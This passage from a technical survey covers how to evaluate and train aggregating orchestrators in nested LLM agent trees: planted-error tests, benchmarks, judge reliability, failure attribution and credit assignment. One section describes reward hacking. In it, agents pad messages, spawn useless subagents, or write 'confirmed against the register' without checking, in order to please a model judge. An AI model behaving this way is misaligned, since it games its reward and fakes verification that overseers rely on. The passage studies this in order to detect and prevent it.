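Anthropic's experiment with a lying scout used the same principle, since the honest reports eventually contradicted the lie. In Chen and colleagues' chain, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 failed to recover from conflicting outputs, and Opus 4.8 recovered in only 10% of runs. More computation may not help. In the acoustics study, raising an agent's reasoning effort did not improve its answers when it had two contradictory sources. That result covers one agent in one setting, but it is a reason to test a parent at the effort level it will use instead of assuming that a higher one will resolve conflicts.

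### Perfect children

If every report a parent receives is correct and complete, any error or omission in the parent's own report is its own doing. The developer writes three correct reports on A, B and C for the northern sub-orchestrator, and three correct regional reports for the root. The developer can then measure how often a parent adds an error and how much it leaves out. These measurements, combined with the results from leaf tests and planted errors, provide all the rates in the formula for the root's accuracy.

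Horstmann and colleagues ran a similar test in the fruit fly analysis by giving a single agent correct earlier outputs. The improvement in such a test shows how much of the failure came from the inputs.

When the child agents' outputs are all correct, a parent agent can score well by copying them upward without checking them. To test whether the parent checks, the developer needs to plant errors in those outputs.

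The share of cases where at least one child is right is a parent's maximum score only if the parent selects one child's answer. When Lee and colleagues had a stronger model combine GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts, it scored higher on one benchmark than a perfect selector would have, because it could assemble a right answer from several wrong attempts. In the supplier example, one leaf might get the certificate number right and another the date.

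### Scoring a stage only where the last one succeeded

An alternative that takes less work than writing perfect reports is to run the system normally and score each stage only on the cases where the previous stage was right. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this method for a system that routes questions to specialist agents. The evaluation first checks whether a question reached the right agents. It scores the documents they retrieved only for correctly routed questions, and then scores the final answer. This keeps routing mistakes from lowering the retrieval score. By working on the most damaging routing errors, Microsoft's team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

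The drawback is that changing one stage changes the set of cases on which the next stage is scored. Suppose the router handles 70 of 100 questions correctly, and retrieval succeeds on 63 of those, or 90%. After an improvement, the router handles 88 correctly, but the 18 extra questions are harder, and retrieval succeeds on only 11 of them. The retrieval score falls to 84%, although retrieval is no worse on any question.

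If the developer keeps only cases where every child was right, the method can't measure the catch rate, because no wrong reports remain for the parent to catch. It can still measure added errors and retention.

### What to count

The table defines the measures and gives results for an invented sub-orchestrator. The developer has 200 frozen cases with three reports each. In 60 cases one report is wrong, and in the other 140 all three are correct, which leaves 540 correct reports with one relevant finding each. Another 60 cases test conflicts and escalation.

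| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong reports that the parent rejects or corrects | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| False rejection | Correct reports that it rejects or wrongly changes | 27 of 540 (5%) |
| Retention | Correct, relevant findings that survive into its report | 459 of 540 (85%) |
| Added errors | Cases with three correct reports where its own report contains an error | 3 of 140 (2%) |
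| Accuracy on conflicts | Conflicts settled by the evidence in which it takes the right side | 19 of 20 with the majority right, 12 of 20 with only a minority right |
| Calibration | How well its stated confidence matches how often it is right | Right on 78 of 100 findings it called 90% certain |
| Escalation when needed | Cases the reports cannot settle that it passes up | 14 of 20 |
| Needless escalation | Cases with three correct, sufficient reports that it passes up | 6 of 140 |

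Several of these measures make sense only in pairs. A parent that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and one that escalates everything never misses a case it should have escalated. False rejection and retention overlap but differ. Of the 81 correct findings this parent lost, it rejected or changed 27 and silently left out 54.

Planting errors also inflates the share of a parent's rejections that are justified, compared with normal use. In the test, 42 of 69 rejections (61%) were justified, but one report in ten was wrong, compared with one in twenty in the supplier tree. At the supplier tree's error rate, with the same catch and false-rejection rates, only about 42% would be justified, and the leaves would spend much of their time redoing correct work.

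Calibration matters because the level above may rely on the stated confidence. Lee and colleagues tried choosing the one of the eight attempts with the highest stated confidence. With GLM-4.7-Flash, this raised the BrowseComp score from 27% to 51%, but the score on a set of hard medical questions rose only from 8.7 to 9.9. With MiniMax-M2.5, the medical score fell slightly. The developer therefore has to measure calibration on the kind of task the parent will do.

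### What 60 planted errors can show

In the invented example, catching 42 of 60 planted errors gives a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. If the leaves are wrong 5% of the time, each parent adds an error 2% of the time, and the root catches errors at the same rate, the root of the supplier tree is right about 93% of the time. With catch rates at the low and high ends of the interval, it is right 88% and 95% of the time. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the catch rate would take about 320 planted errors.

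The range of 88% to 95% assumes that the parents' own error rate is known. Three added errors in 140 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 6%. With the catch rate held at 70%, that uncertainty alone could put the root anywhere from 85% to 95%.

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the planted errors were unlike the leaves' real errors. Suppose 40 of the 60 wrong reports contained a visible contradiction, such as "valid, expired 3 March", and 20 said only "valid". The parent caught 38 of the first kind (95%) and four of the second (20%). It caught those four by asking the leaf for the register entry, which the developer had prepared as a follow-up answer. If three quarters of the leaves' real errors were of the second kind, the overall catch rate would be about 39%, and the root would be right only 80% of the time. Running more cases with the same mixture would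 narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong, so the developer should report the catch rate for each kind separately and estimate how common each kind is in real traces.

Frozen cases are better suited to comparing two parents than to predicting the accuracy of the whole tree. Suppose one parent catches 42 of the 60 errors and a second catches 48. If both were tested on the same cases, and the second caught everything the first did plus six more, equally good parents would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. If they were tested on different cases, the same gap could easily be chance.

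### SwarmBench

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores aggregation separately from an orchestrator's other work. The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 samples each. Three tasks mainly test decomposition: competition maths, downloading the right files from among near-duplicates, and answering questions about large sets of documents. Three mainly test delegation: reviewing a paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a computer fault, and directing helpers in a treasure hunt. The two aggregation tasks are writing a survey article from several papers and filling in a table with facts from the web.

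The orchestrator receives only part of the task and is not allowed to use tools or answer by itself. It has to create child agents, choose their models from a fixed pool of six, brief them and combine their work. These restrictions prevent a strong orchestrator from making up for poor delegation by doing the task alone.

Ten models took the orchestrator's role. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, and led on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5 but wrote better surveys, scoring 58.7 to GPT-5.4's 48.2. Scores on the web table ranged from 11 to 39. Some of the tests were repeated five times, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the larger gaps are unlikely to come from variation between runs.

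A model judge also read the traces and scored each orchestrator from 0 to 100 on decomposition, delegation and aggregation. Aggregation scores were consistently the lowest of the three. They dropped furthest on the two tasks chosen to test aggregation, and weaker orchestrators did especially badly.

This result agrees with the losses in other experiments, but it doesn't isolate aggregation as a frozen test would, because each orchestrator combined reports from children that it had created and briefed. If a vague brief produced three overlapping reports, that delegation mistake could lower the aggregation score. The judge's instructions also describe aggregation as implicit reasoning that the judge must infer from what the orchestrator does next. The listed signs of good aggregation include resolving disagreements between children and changing course when new evidence contradicts an initial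 guess. A run where the children agree offers few chances to do either. Replaying one fixed set of reports for all ten orchestrators would keep delegation mistakes out of the score, and planting conflicts in those reports would create more chances to show good aggregation.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether orchestrators could improve. They summarised lessons from GPT-5.4's earlier runs and added them to its context, which raised its survey score from 48.2 to 54.7 and its web table score from 38.7 to 41.6. The same lessons raised Claude Haiku 4.5's survey score by 10.9 points. But lessons from a different task, the document questions, cut Haiku's web table score from 19.1 to 11.4. Some of the orchestrators' weakness therefore seems to come from not knowing how to handle a particular kind of task.

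SwarmBench scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do as a sub-orchestrator. The benchmark has one orchestrator over one layer of children, so it includes no sub-orchestrators, and stronger models have since replaced those at the top of its table.

### How far to trust a model judge

To check the judge, Gao and colleagues had a person score 50 traces from each of the eight tasks. They calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares their rankings.

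| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Delegation | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Aggregation | 0.726 | 0.739 |

These correlations are high enough for the judge to be useful in comparing average scores across many traces, but too low to rely on it in a single case. A Pearson correlation of 0.726 means that the judge's scores account for only about half of the variation in the person's scores.

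The two correlations also don't confirm that aggregation is the weakest skill. If the judge took 15 points off every aggregation score, both correlations would stay the same, but aggregation could drop from the highest-scoring skill to the lowest. To test the ranking, the researchers would need to compare the person's average scores for the three skills. Having a second person score the traces would also help. With only one, nobody knows how closely two people would agree, or whether 0.726 is close to the best a judge could do.

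When a judge decides whether a parent caught an error, its mistakes distort the catch rate in a predictable way. Suppose it recognises a real catch with probability s and mistakes a miss for a catch with probability f. If the true catch rate is d, the judge will report

sd + f(1 − d).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a parent that catches 40% of errors appears to catch 48%, and one that catches 90% appears to catch 83%. The judge has shrunk a gap of 50 points to 35. A developer who has people label a sample of the cases can estimate s and f and correct the result:

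d = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

A reported rate of 70% would then become about 71%. The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, which won't be true for every parent. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all parents, which may be false if the judge gives confident writing higher scores.

The judge can also compare two reports instead of scoring each one. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) does this for an agent's own output, the intermediate outputs that later agents will use, and the final answer. It instructs the judge to prefer a clearly correct answer to a longer or more confident one. Comparison avoids inconsistent scoring scales, but it shows only which parent did better, not what share of errors each one caught.

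Planted errors reduce the need for a judge, because a program can look for the altered fact. But automatic checks can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) cites an audit of 2,334 public records from an agent benchmark's airline tasks. In 1,523 of them, the benchmark's correct actions appeared after the agent's. Fifty-eight records showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls. A developer who builds frozen cases from saved records should first check that the records contain only what the agents did.

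### OrchBench and what simulation leaves out

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the child agents. It gives a model a task already divided into subtasks and a map of which subtasks need results from which others. The model decides which agent does each subtask, which results to pass between agents, and how much to compress them. A program then calculates the plan's quality, time and cost without running any agents.

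Every result starts with a quality of 1. If a plan forgets to send a needed result to another agent, the simulator multiplies that result's contribution by 0.5. Compression also lowers quality, and some kinds of result suffer more from it than others. A subtask that depends on several results takes the geometric mean of their qualities. Suppose three agents check suppliers A, B and C, and the plan forgets to pass on the report about B. The regional report then has a quality of

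(1 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.79.

If the report on B arrives in full but wrongly states that the certificate is valid, the regional report still has a quality of 1. The simulator has no wrong reports, no conflicts, and no parent that could catch an error. It measures whether a plan delivers information to the agents that need it, so it tests retention through planning. It also takes the decomposition as given.

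Within those limits, it shows how well models plan transfers at sizes that would be expensive to test with real agents. With 10 subtasks, the nine models tested omitted fewer than one necessary transfer per plan on average. With 100, their averages ranged from 0.07 to 22.7 omitted transfers. In a separate test with 1,000 subtasks, plans by Claude Opus 4.8 covered only 44% of the necessary transfers, while plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro covered all of them. At 100 subtasks, quality had a correlation of 0.61 with coverage of transfers and almost none with the number of agents.

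Ren and colleagues also reran the plans of a strong and a weak planner with all missing transfers filled in and no loss from compression. Both planners then had a quality of about 0.93. The entire difference in quality therefore came from lost information, which is expected because nothing else can go wrong in the simulator.

To test whether the simulation predicts real results, the researchers ran six models in Claude Code. The simulated scores correlated with real quality at 0.816, and the simulation used 1.3% of the tokens. With only six models, the correlation is fragile, and it falls to 0.421 without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, one of the weaker planners. In a more practical test, the researchers took the plans for 20 real tasks and added to each the one transfer that the simulator rated most useful, or none if no addition helped. The average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. OrchBench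 therefore looks useful for finding missing handoffs before a run, but it cannot replace planted errors for testing what a parent does with the reports it receives.

### Testing more than one orchestrating layer

No published benchmark seems to score aggregation decisions across two or more orchestrating layers. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) varies its tasks in five ways, including depth, but depth there means the structure of the task, and a single orchestrator creates the agents. *DecisionBench* (2026) leaves multi-step delegation to future methods. Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game comes closest, since its agents nest up to ten levels deep and each is scored on its own task, but that score doesn't separate combining results from dividing the work. A lack of systems to test doesn't explain the gap, because the coding agents mentioned already nest, and the framework in *Orchestral AI* (2026)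 lets subagents start further subagents without a fixed limit.

Until such a benchmark exists, developers can test each orchestrator with frozen reports, though larger trees need more runs. With three children per parent, a tree with one, two or three combining layers has one, four or 13 orchestrators. At 200 cases per orchestrator, testing them all takes 200, 800 or 2,600 runs. Developers can run fewer tests where orchestrators share a model, instructions and type of input. The three regional sub-orchestrators in the supplier tree could share one test, leaving two tests and 400 runs.

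Realistic errors for testing the root are harder to obtain, because a regional report is a sub-orchestrator's summary and its errors don't look like those in a leaf report. The best source is the sub-orchestrator's own failures. In the invented example, it missed 18 of 60 planted errors, and any of those 18 reports that still contain the error are the kind the root would have to catch. But 18 cases are too few. If the root caught nine of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 29% to 71%. To collect 60 such reports, the developer would have to plant about 200 errors among the leaves, or nearly 670 if there were another layer that also caught 70% of the errors that reached it.

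## Tracing a failure to the level that caused it

Suppose the manufacturer buys from supplier B and then discovers the expired certificate. The developer has the trace of the run and must decide which agent to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. It is harder than testing a parent with planted errors, because the developer knows only that the answer was wrong and must work backwards to find the cause.

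### The first error and the last chance to catch it

Most research uses a counterfactual test, which asks whether the run would have succeeded if one particular step had been correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, take this test from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Several steps can pass the test, so the rule picks the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would make the run succeed.

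In the supplier example, three steps pass the test. The run would have succeeded if the leaf had read the certificate correctly, if the northern sub-orchestrator had rejected the leaf's report, or if the root had looked the certificate up before recommending B. The rule assigns the failure to the leaf because its error came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They blame the step at which failure becomes inevitable:

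t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t fails.

Under this rule, an error does not determine which agent is at fault while an agent whose job includes checking can still catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it two steps later, the verifier is at fault.

| Step | Would correcting it save the run? | Could a later agent still save the run? |
|---|---|---|
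| The leaf reports B's expired certificate as valid | Yes, so this is the first error | Yes, the sub-orchestrator or the root |
| The northern sub-orchestrator accepts the report | Yes | Yes, if the root can check it |
| The root recommends B | Yes | No, so this is the last chance |

Under the second rule, the root is at fault if it could have checked the certificate and had a duty to. If the regional report said only "three certified suppliers" and gave no link, the failure arguably became inevitable one level down, at the northern sub-orchestrator. The label therefore depends on what the annotator thinks the root should have checked.

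Both rules tend to overlook sub-orchestrators. The first assigns a failure to a sub-orchestrator only if it introduced the error, and the second only if no agent above it could have caught the error. If every sub-orchestrator accepts whatever it receives, the first rule could assign every failure to a leaf and the second could assign them all to the root. A developer can avoid this by recording, for each failed run, the agent that introduced the error and every parent that received the error with enough information to notice it.

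The counterfactual test can also give odd results when a run contains two errors. Suppose the leaf for supplier A has also reported an expired certificate as valid, and the root would choose A if B were ruled out. Correcting either leaf alone still leads to a bad purchase, so neither passes the test. The earliest step that passes is the northern sub-orchestrator's, because a correct regional report would have ruled out both suppliers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is designed to find a single decisive error and that they have not tested it on failures that build up from several small ones.

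People also find it hard to agree on the labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the annotators discussed their differences, alpha was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step.

### From subtask to agent to step

A trace lists events chronologically, and a model that reads a long trace from start to finish often misses connections between distant steps. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turns the trace into a graph and then searches the graph from the top down.

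To build the graph, a language model divides the run into subtasks, guided by two solved examples of similar tasks, and checks the division against the log. Within each subtask, it records what each agent observed, thought and did, and what resulted. It then draws links between subtasks, between agents, and between single steps where one used another's output.

The search needs a standard of correctness, but a failed run usually has a known right answer only for its final output, if at all. CHIEF therefore has the model write a standard for each subtask, consisting of a goal, preconditions, relevant evidence and acceptance criteria. It works back from the last subtask, marking those whose output falls short. Within each marked subtask, it looks for agents whose behaviour conflicts with the preconditions or evidence, then examines only those agents' steps. In the supplier run, the standard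 for the northern region might require every supplier to have a current entry in the issuer's register. The region's result would fail that standard, CHIEF would flag the leaf for B, and the search would end at the step where the leaf misread the page.

By now CHIEF may have several suspects, some of which only inherited the error. It applies four checks:

1. If a step received sound inputs and produced a wrong output, the fault lies there.
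2. If agents went round in a loop, the orchestrator is at fault if it kept giving essentially the same order despite error messages. The child is at fault if the orchestrator tried sensible alternatives and the child kept failing.
3. If a wrong value passed through several steps, the fault lies where a correct value first became wrong.
4. If a later step put an error right, the error does not count.

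The third check closely follows the first-error rule. If a sub-orchestrator copies a leaf's false "certificate valid" into its report, CHIEF treats the sub-orchestrator as only passing on the error and traces the failure to the leaf. This helps a developer who wants to improve the leaf, but it hides the aggregation decisions that level-by-level evaluation is supposed to score.

The method depends on the standards for the subtasks. On the longer runs in Who&When, the graph alone raised the share of correctly named steps from 5% to 19% but lowered the share of correctly named agents from 50% to 38%. When Wang and colleagues added the standards and the four checks, the shares rose to 29% for steps and 78% for agents. But if the model writes a poor standard, the search can follow the wrong branch from the start.

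### Three other ways to narrow the search

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure became visible. It traces the information used at that step back to its sources, then works forward, marking where an error entered, where it changed and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without making progress. Each search proposes at most two candidates, and a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

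The loop search matters because a loop may contain no false statement to trace. For example, an orchestrator might keep asking for more work and never stop. Without the search, the share of correct steps on Who&When's automatically assembled teams fell from 50% to 33%.

DUOTRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, comes closest to the shape of a nested system. It represents a run as a tree in which each step hangs below the step that called it. A small neural network learns what successful runs look like and gives every step in a failed run a score Z for how unusual it is. The ranking adds a bonus if a step is more unusual than its parent step:

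rank = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of the parent step),

where α sets the size of the bonus. DUOTRACE keeps the top 20% of steps, together with the steps directly above and below each one, and gives only these to a model that decides who was at fault. In the supplier tree, a leaf that behaved strangely under a sub-orchestrator that behaved normally would rank high.

Zhang and colleagues stress that an unusual step didn't necessarily cause the failure. A step that did cause it can also look normal, which is probably a worse problem for aggregation. Parents accept reports in nearly every successful run, so a parent that accepts a false one looks normal. The northern sub-orchestrator would still be passed to the judge because it neighbours a suspicious leaf, but the root might not be.

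ECHO, an older method, combines several opinions (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025, *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*). It gives a model the steps next to the one under examination in full, those a little further away in shortened form, and the rest of the run as a list of milestones. Three analysts each name a culprit. They are drawn from a pool of six with different instructions, such as demanding clear proof or questioning every assumption. A vote weighted by the analysts' stated confidence then selects the agent at fault, followed by the step. ECHO measures distance by position in the log, which suits a tree poorly because, when many leaves work at once, the brief that misled a leaf may be hundreds of entries away.

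### How often the methods are right

Who&When contains 58 runs of Magentic-One, a hand-built system with one orchestrator, and 126 runs of teams that a program called Captain-Agent assembled. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named the right agent or the exact step. In these tests, CHIEF, EMFA and ECHO ran without the correct answer to the task, and DUOTRACE's judge received the task and the selected steps.

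| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | Assembled teams, agent | Assembled teams, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| ECHO | 67.9 | 26.8 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| DUOTRACE with an existing judge, CORRECT | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |

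DUOTRACE's step accuracy is almost nine points higher than EMFA's on the assembled teams, but Liao and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and present EMFA's as the best so far. On the Magentic-One runs, the order of the top three means very little, because their scores of 29.3%, 31.0% and 32.8% correspond to 17, 18 and 19 correct steps in 58 runs. The 95% interval around the highest score extends from about 22% to 46%.

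An older method did better on those runs by repeating each failed task many times and comparing the attempts. Given the correct answer, it identified the right step 41.4% of the time. It used about 432,000 tokens per case, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

Who&When's traces record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. TraceElephant therefore includes the inputs, the agents' instructions and a working copy of each system. Given everything except the working copy, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the system description, these figures dropped to 54% and 17%.

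Inputs are especially important for judging a parent. If the trace records only that the northern sub-orchestrator wrote "three certified suppliers", nobody can tell whether it received "valid" or "valid, expired 3 March".

Chen and colleagues used the working copy for a more direct test. They reran up to three suspected steps, changed the input to steer the agent away from the supposed error, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose to 33.3%. They did not run the tasks to the end because many failures came from the system's design, and a corrected run could fail again for another reason. Even the rerun therefore checks only whether the next three steps improve, while CHIEF and EMFA use a model to reason about a hypothetical correction.

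The method got these scores when it was given the correct answer. Without it, the same procedure correctly identified 60.6% of agents and 27.6% of steps. In the Magentic-One runs, attribution found 52% of the decisive steps that came late but only 8% of those that came early, although early steps caused most of that system's failures. An orchestrator's bad plan may do no visible damage until its child agents have worked on it for a long time.

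Most of these tests used GPT-4o or models from 2025, and current models may well do better. But the benchmarks only contain systems with one orchestrator or none, so they don't measure how well any method distinguishes a leaf's failure from a sub-orchestrator's or the root's. Performance is also lower on unfamiliar traces. On LongRCA RealWorld, DUOTRACE with CORRECT identified the right agent in 68.8% of cases but the right step in only 22.9%.

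A developer can still use these methods to decide which steps to read, and reading a few dozen steps is far less work than reading the whole trace of thirteen agents. On Who&When, DUOTRACE flagged a fifth of the steps, and these included the labelled step in 91% of Magentic-One runs and 98% of the others. When given the correct answer, ECHO picked the exact step in 28.1% of the Magentic-One runs and came within five steps of it in 61.4%.

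### Do orchestrators cause most failures?

Researchers can label many failed runs and count how often each kind of agent was at fault. Two studies from 2026 differ widely on the orchestrator's share. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator on average across four systems, and 79% in a system that retrieves and combines documents. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners account for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, while agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world account for around half.

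| | Zhu and colleagues | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Four, each with one orchestrator over specialised agents | Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which has a single agent |
| Possible labels | Orchestrator (planning and routing errors) or executor (errors in using tools) | Any component, such as the planner, the web agent or the code editor |
| If both made mistakes | No stated rule | The step at which failure became inevitable |
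| Orchestrators' share | 64% to 79% | 18% to 29% |

The difference in systems explains at most some of the gap, because Zhu and colleagues modelled one of their four systems on Magentic-One, and both studies took tasks from the same two benchmarks of general assistance and web research. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the orchestrator in all four systems, so their result may partly reflect that model's weakness at managing other agents.

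The choice of labels probably matters more. With only two options, an annotator has to assign every failure of reasoning or coordination to one of them, and "errors in using tools" is a narrow category. Zhu and colleagues blame the orchestrator when it fails to reconcile conflicting reports, which is reasonable because settling conflicts is an aggregation decision. TraceElephant's annotators could instead blame a verifier or a data-processing agent.

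TraceElephant's rule moves blame from the agent that made an error to the agent that should have caught it, so orchestrators should receive a high share of the blame. They don't, which suggests that the annotators rarely considered an orchestrator responsible for checking its children's work, or that the orchestrators seldom had a real chance to check it. The published percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

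Zhu and colleagues offer another reason for their own high figure. An orchestrator can often make up for a child's mistake by changing the plan, in which case the run succeeds and the child's mistake is not counted. If the orchestrator fails to do so, it may loop or give up early, and the visible failure is then the orchestrator's rather than the child's.

This effect can be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that children make a serious mistake in 40 of 100 runs, and the orchestrator repairs 20 of them. In 14 of the other 20, it tries to repair the mistake but gets stuck, and in six it doesn't notice the mistake. Five more runs fail because the orchestrator makes a bad plan, bringing the total to 25 failures. An annotator who blames whichever agent made the first error would attribute five of these failures, or 20%, to the orchestrator, while one who also blames it for the failed repairs would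 attribute 19, or 76%.

In the supplier tree, the second way of counting would penalise a northern sub-orchestrator that ran out of steps after sending the leaf back to the register three times, but not one that copied the false report upward. A developer who acted on these counts might replace the better parent. Before changing anything, the developer can replay the reports that the parent received to see whether another parent would have handled them correctly.

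### The same problem in training

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that earns a reward. In a tree of agents, someone has to decide how much of the reward each agent gets, which is called credit assignment. Training may involve many thousands of traces, too many to read one by one.

The simplest answer is a team reward, which gives every agent the root's score. Nobody has to judge who did what, and no agent can score well when the system fails. But if the root picks a sound southern supplier, the leaf that misreported B's certificate scores as well as the others, and if the root picks B, the eight leaves that made no mistake are marked down too.

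In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of work up to May 2026, Zhang (2026) argues that this signal becomes harder to use as runs get longer, because each decision accounts for less of the variation in the shared score. Zhang offers this as an informal observation, without proof, but the supplier calculation shows the effect. When every parent catches half the wrong reports, the root is right 85% of the time. If the northern sub-orchestrator alone improves its catch rate to 80%, its own report is right 95% of the time instead of 91%, but the root is right only 87% of the time.

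An experimenter who scored only the root would need about 5,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, compared with about 560 if they scored the northern report directly. A training algorithm has to find the same small difference in the same noise, even though it doesn't run a significance test.

### A separate reward for each aggregation

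The alternative is to score the combining step itself. Zhang suggests, for example, checking whether a parent's combined output contains the key fact that the next decision needs. Few methods do this. One in the survey, M-GRPO, trains the agent that combines the summaries separately from the agents below it. Another, Context-Folding, gives each branch roughly the reward of the main task, with about 0.2 added or subtracted depending on whether the branch kept to its scope, so most of the reward still depends on the team's result. Zhang found no method that trains an aggregator to represent how uncertain its children's claims are, and none that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

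Aggregation decisions are in one respect easier to evaluate than delegation decisions, because the report already exists when the parent decides whether to accept it. The trainer can save the report, have the parent accept it in one continuation and reject it in another, and compare the results without running the children again. To learn whether starting a child was worthwhile, however, the trainer needs a comparison run without the child, which doesn't exist. Zhang therefore argues that a trainer cannot learn the value of that decision from ordinary training runs unless both options occur from comparable starting points.

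The reward also has to put the right price on each kind of mistake. Suppose a trainer rewards the share of reports that a parent correctly accepts or rejects. The invented sub-orchestrator from the frozen-report test caught 70% of wrong reports and rejected 5% of correct ones. With one report in twenty wrong, it would score

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9375,

or about 94%. A parent that accepted everything would score 95%, so training would teach the parent to stop checking. The checking parent comes out ahead only if a missed error costs at least 1.4 times as much as a false rejection. For a component with a safety certificate, the true ratio is surely much higher.

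Rewarding only retention of the key fact has the opposite defect. It would encourage the "aggregation leakage" Zhang describes, in which an orchestrator copies its children's summaries word for word and appears to have made progress. The trainer could discourage this by also limiting the report's length or penalising errors in it.

### Training every level together

Zhang's survey distinguishes training only the orchestrator, with its children frozen, from training them all together. Freezing the children makes credit easier to assign because only one agent's behaviour is changing, but the orchestrator learns to handle the mistakes of those particular children and may need retraining when the developer replaces them. Training all the agents together avoids that limitation but can be unstable. The survey cites evidence that a standard algorithm broke down in this setting until researchers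 scaled the rewards separately for each agent.

Gandhi and colleagues train all levels together by giving every agent in the tree the same model and the same reward formula, which can include a bonus for the success of the agent's children. The shape of the tree creates two further problems.

Leaves greatly outnumber orchestrators, so the model could end up learning mostly how to be a leaf. Gandhi and colleagues correct for this by giving each agent at depth d the weight

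w = N / (L × n),

where N is the number of agents, L the number of levels and n the number of agents at that depth. The supplier tree has 13 agents on three levels. The root gets a weight of 4.33, each sub-orchestrator 1.44 and each leaf 0.48, so every level contributes equally. Without the weights, the leaves would supply 69% of the training examples.

The algorithm also needs a baseline for rewards, so it compares each agent's reward with the average that the root earned in other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.6 and there is no bonus for children, a leaf that succeeds scores +0.4 and a leaf that fails scores −0.6. This puts all agents on one scale and avoids training a second model to predict rewards, but it adds noise because an easy certificate check and a difficult regional report are compared with the same average.

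The delegation bonus doesn't specifically reward catching errors. A sub-orchestrator whose three leaves are all right gets a larger bonus than one that has to correct a leaf, even if both deliver a perfect report. This makes sense if the aim is to teach agents to write briefs that their children can fulfil, and it may be why Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only where the model delegated too little at first. Training a parent to check its children's work would require giving it some wrong reports and scoring how it handles them.

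### Learning to please the grader

Scoring more steps gives a model more to learn from, but also more ways to earn reward without doing the task. Zhang warns that when frequent step scores are added to one score for the final result, the step scores usually dominate. The agents then drift towards whatever the step grader scores highly.

The survey lists several forms of this. Agents write longer messages if a judge scores them, and make pointless tool calls if successful calls earn a reward. An orchestrator that earns a bonus for parallel work may start subagents that do nothing useful. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, faced this problem when training Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents. It gave the orchestrator extra rewards for working in parallel and for subagents that finished their tasks, then reduced both to zero during training so that only the task's result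 counted by the end.

A sub-orchestrator could learn to exploit its grader in a way that is harder to spot. If a model judge rewards signs of careful checking, a report containing "confirmed against the issuer's register" earns the reward whether or not any agent opened the register. The root would then receive more convincing reports with the same number of errors. The problem is worse when the judge comes from the same model family as the agent it grades.

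In published results, methods with many step rewards tend to report smaller gains than methods with few, which Zhang sees as a possible sign of the problem. Zhang treats this as a hypothesis because the studies use different tasks and baselines. Most of the remedies in the survey tie the step score to a result that the agent cannot change with persuasive text. Some methods reward a tool call only if the task also succeeds, and one trains a critic against a program that checks mathematical proofs.

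For aggregation, planted errors that a program can score serve the same purpose, though a parent may learn to recognise them. The trainer should therefore exclude some kinds of planted error from training, then test the parent on those and on real mistakes from its children. If the parent's reward rises but its catch rate on these errors stays the same, it has learned to satisfy the grader.

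## Whether checking each layer can replace checking the whole tree

Even a sub-orchestrator trained to catch errors will miss some, so someone has to check its work too. No person can check everything in a large tree. One alternative is for every agent to check the agents directly below it, while a person checks only the root.

### The inductive argument

The case for this arrangement has the form of a proof by induction, which establishes a claim at the bottom level and then shows that it carries over from each level to the next:

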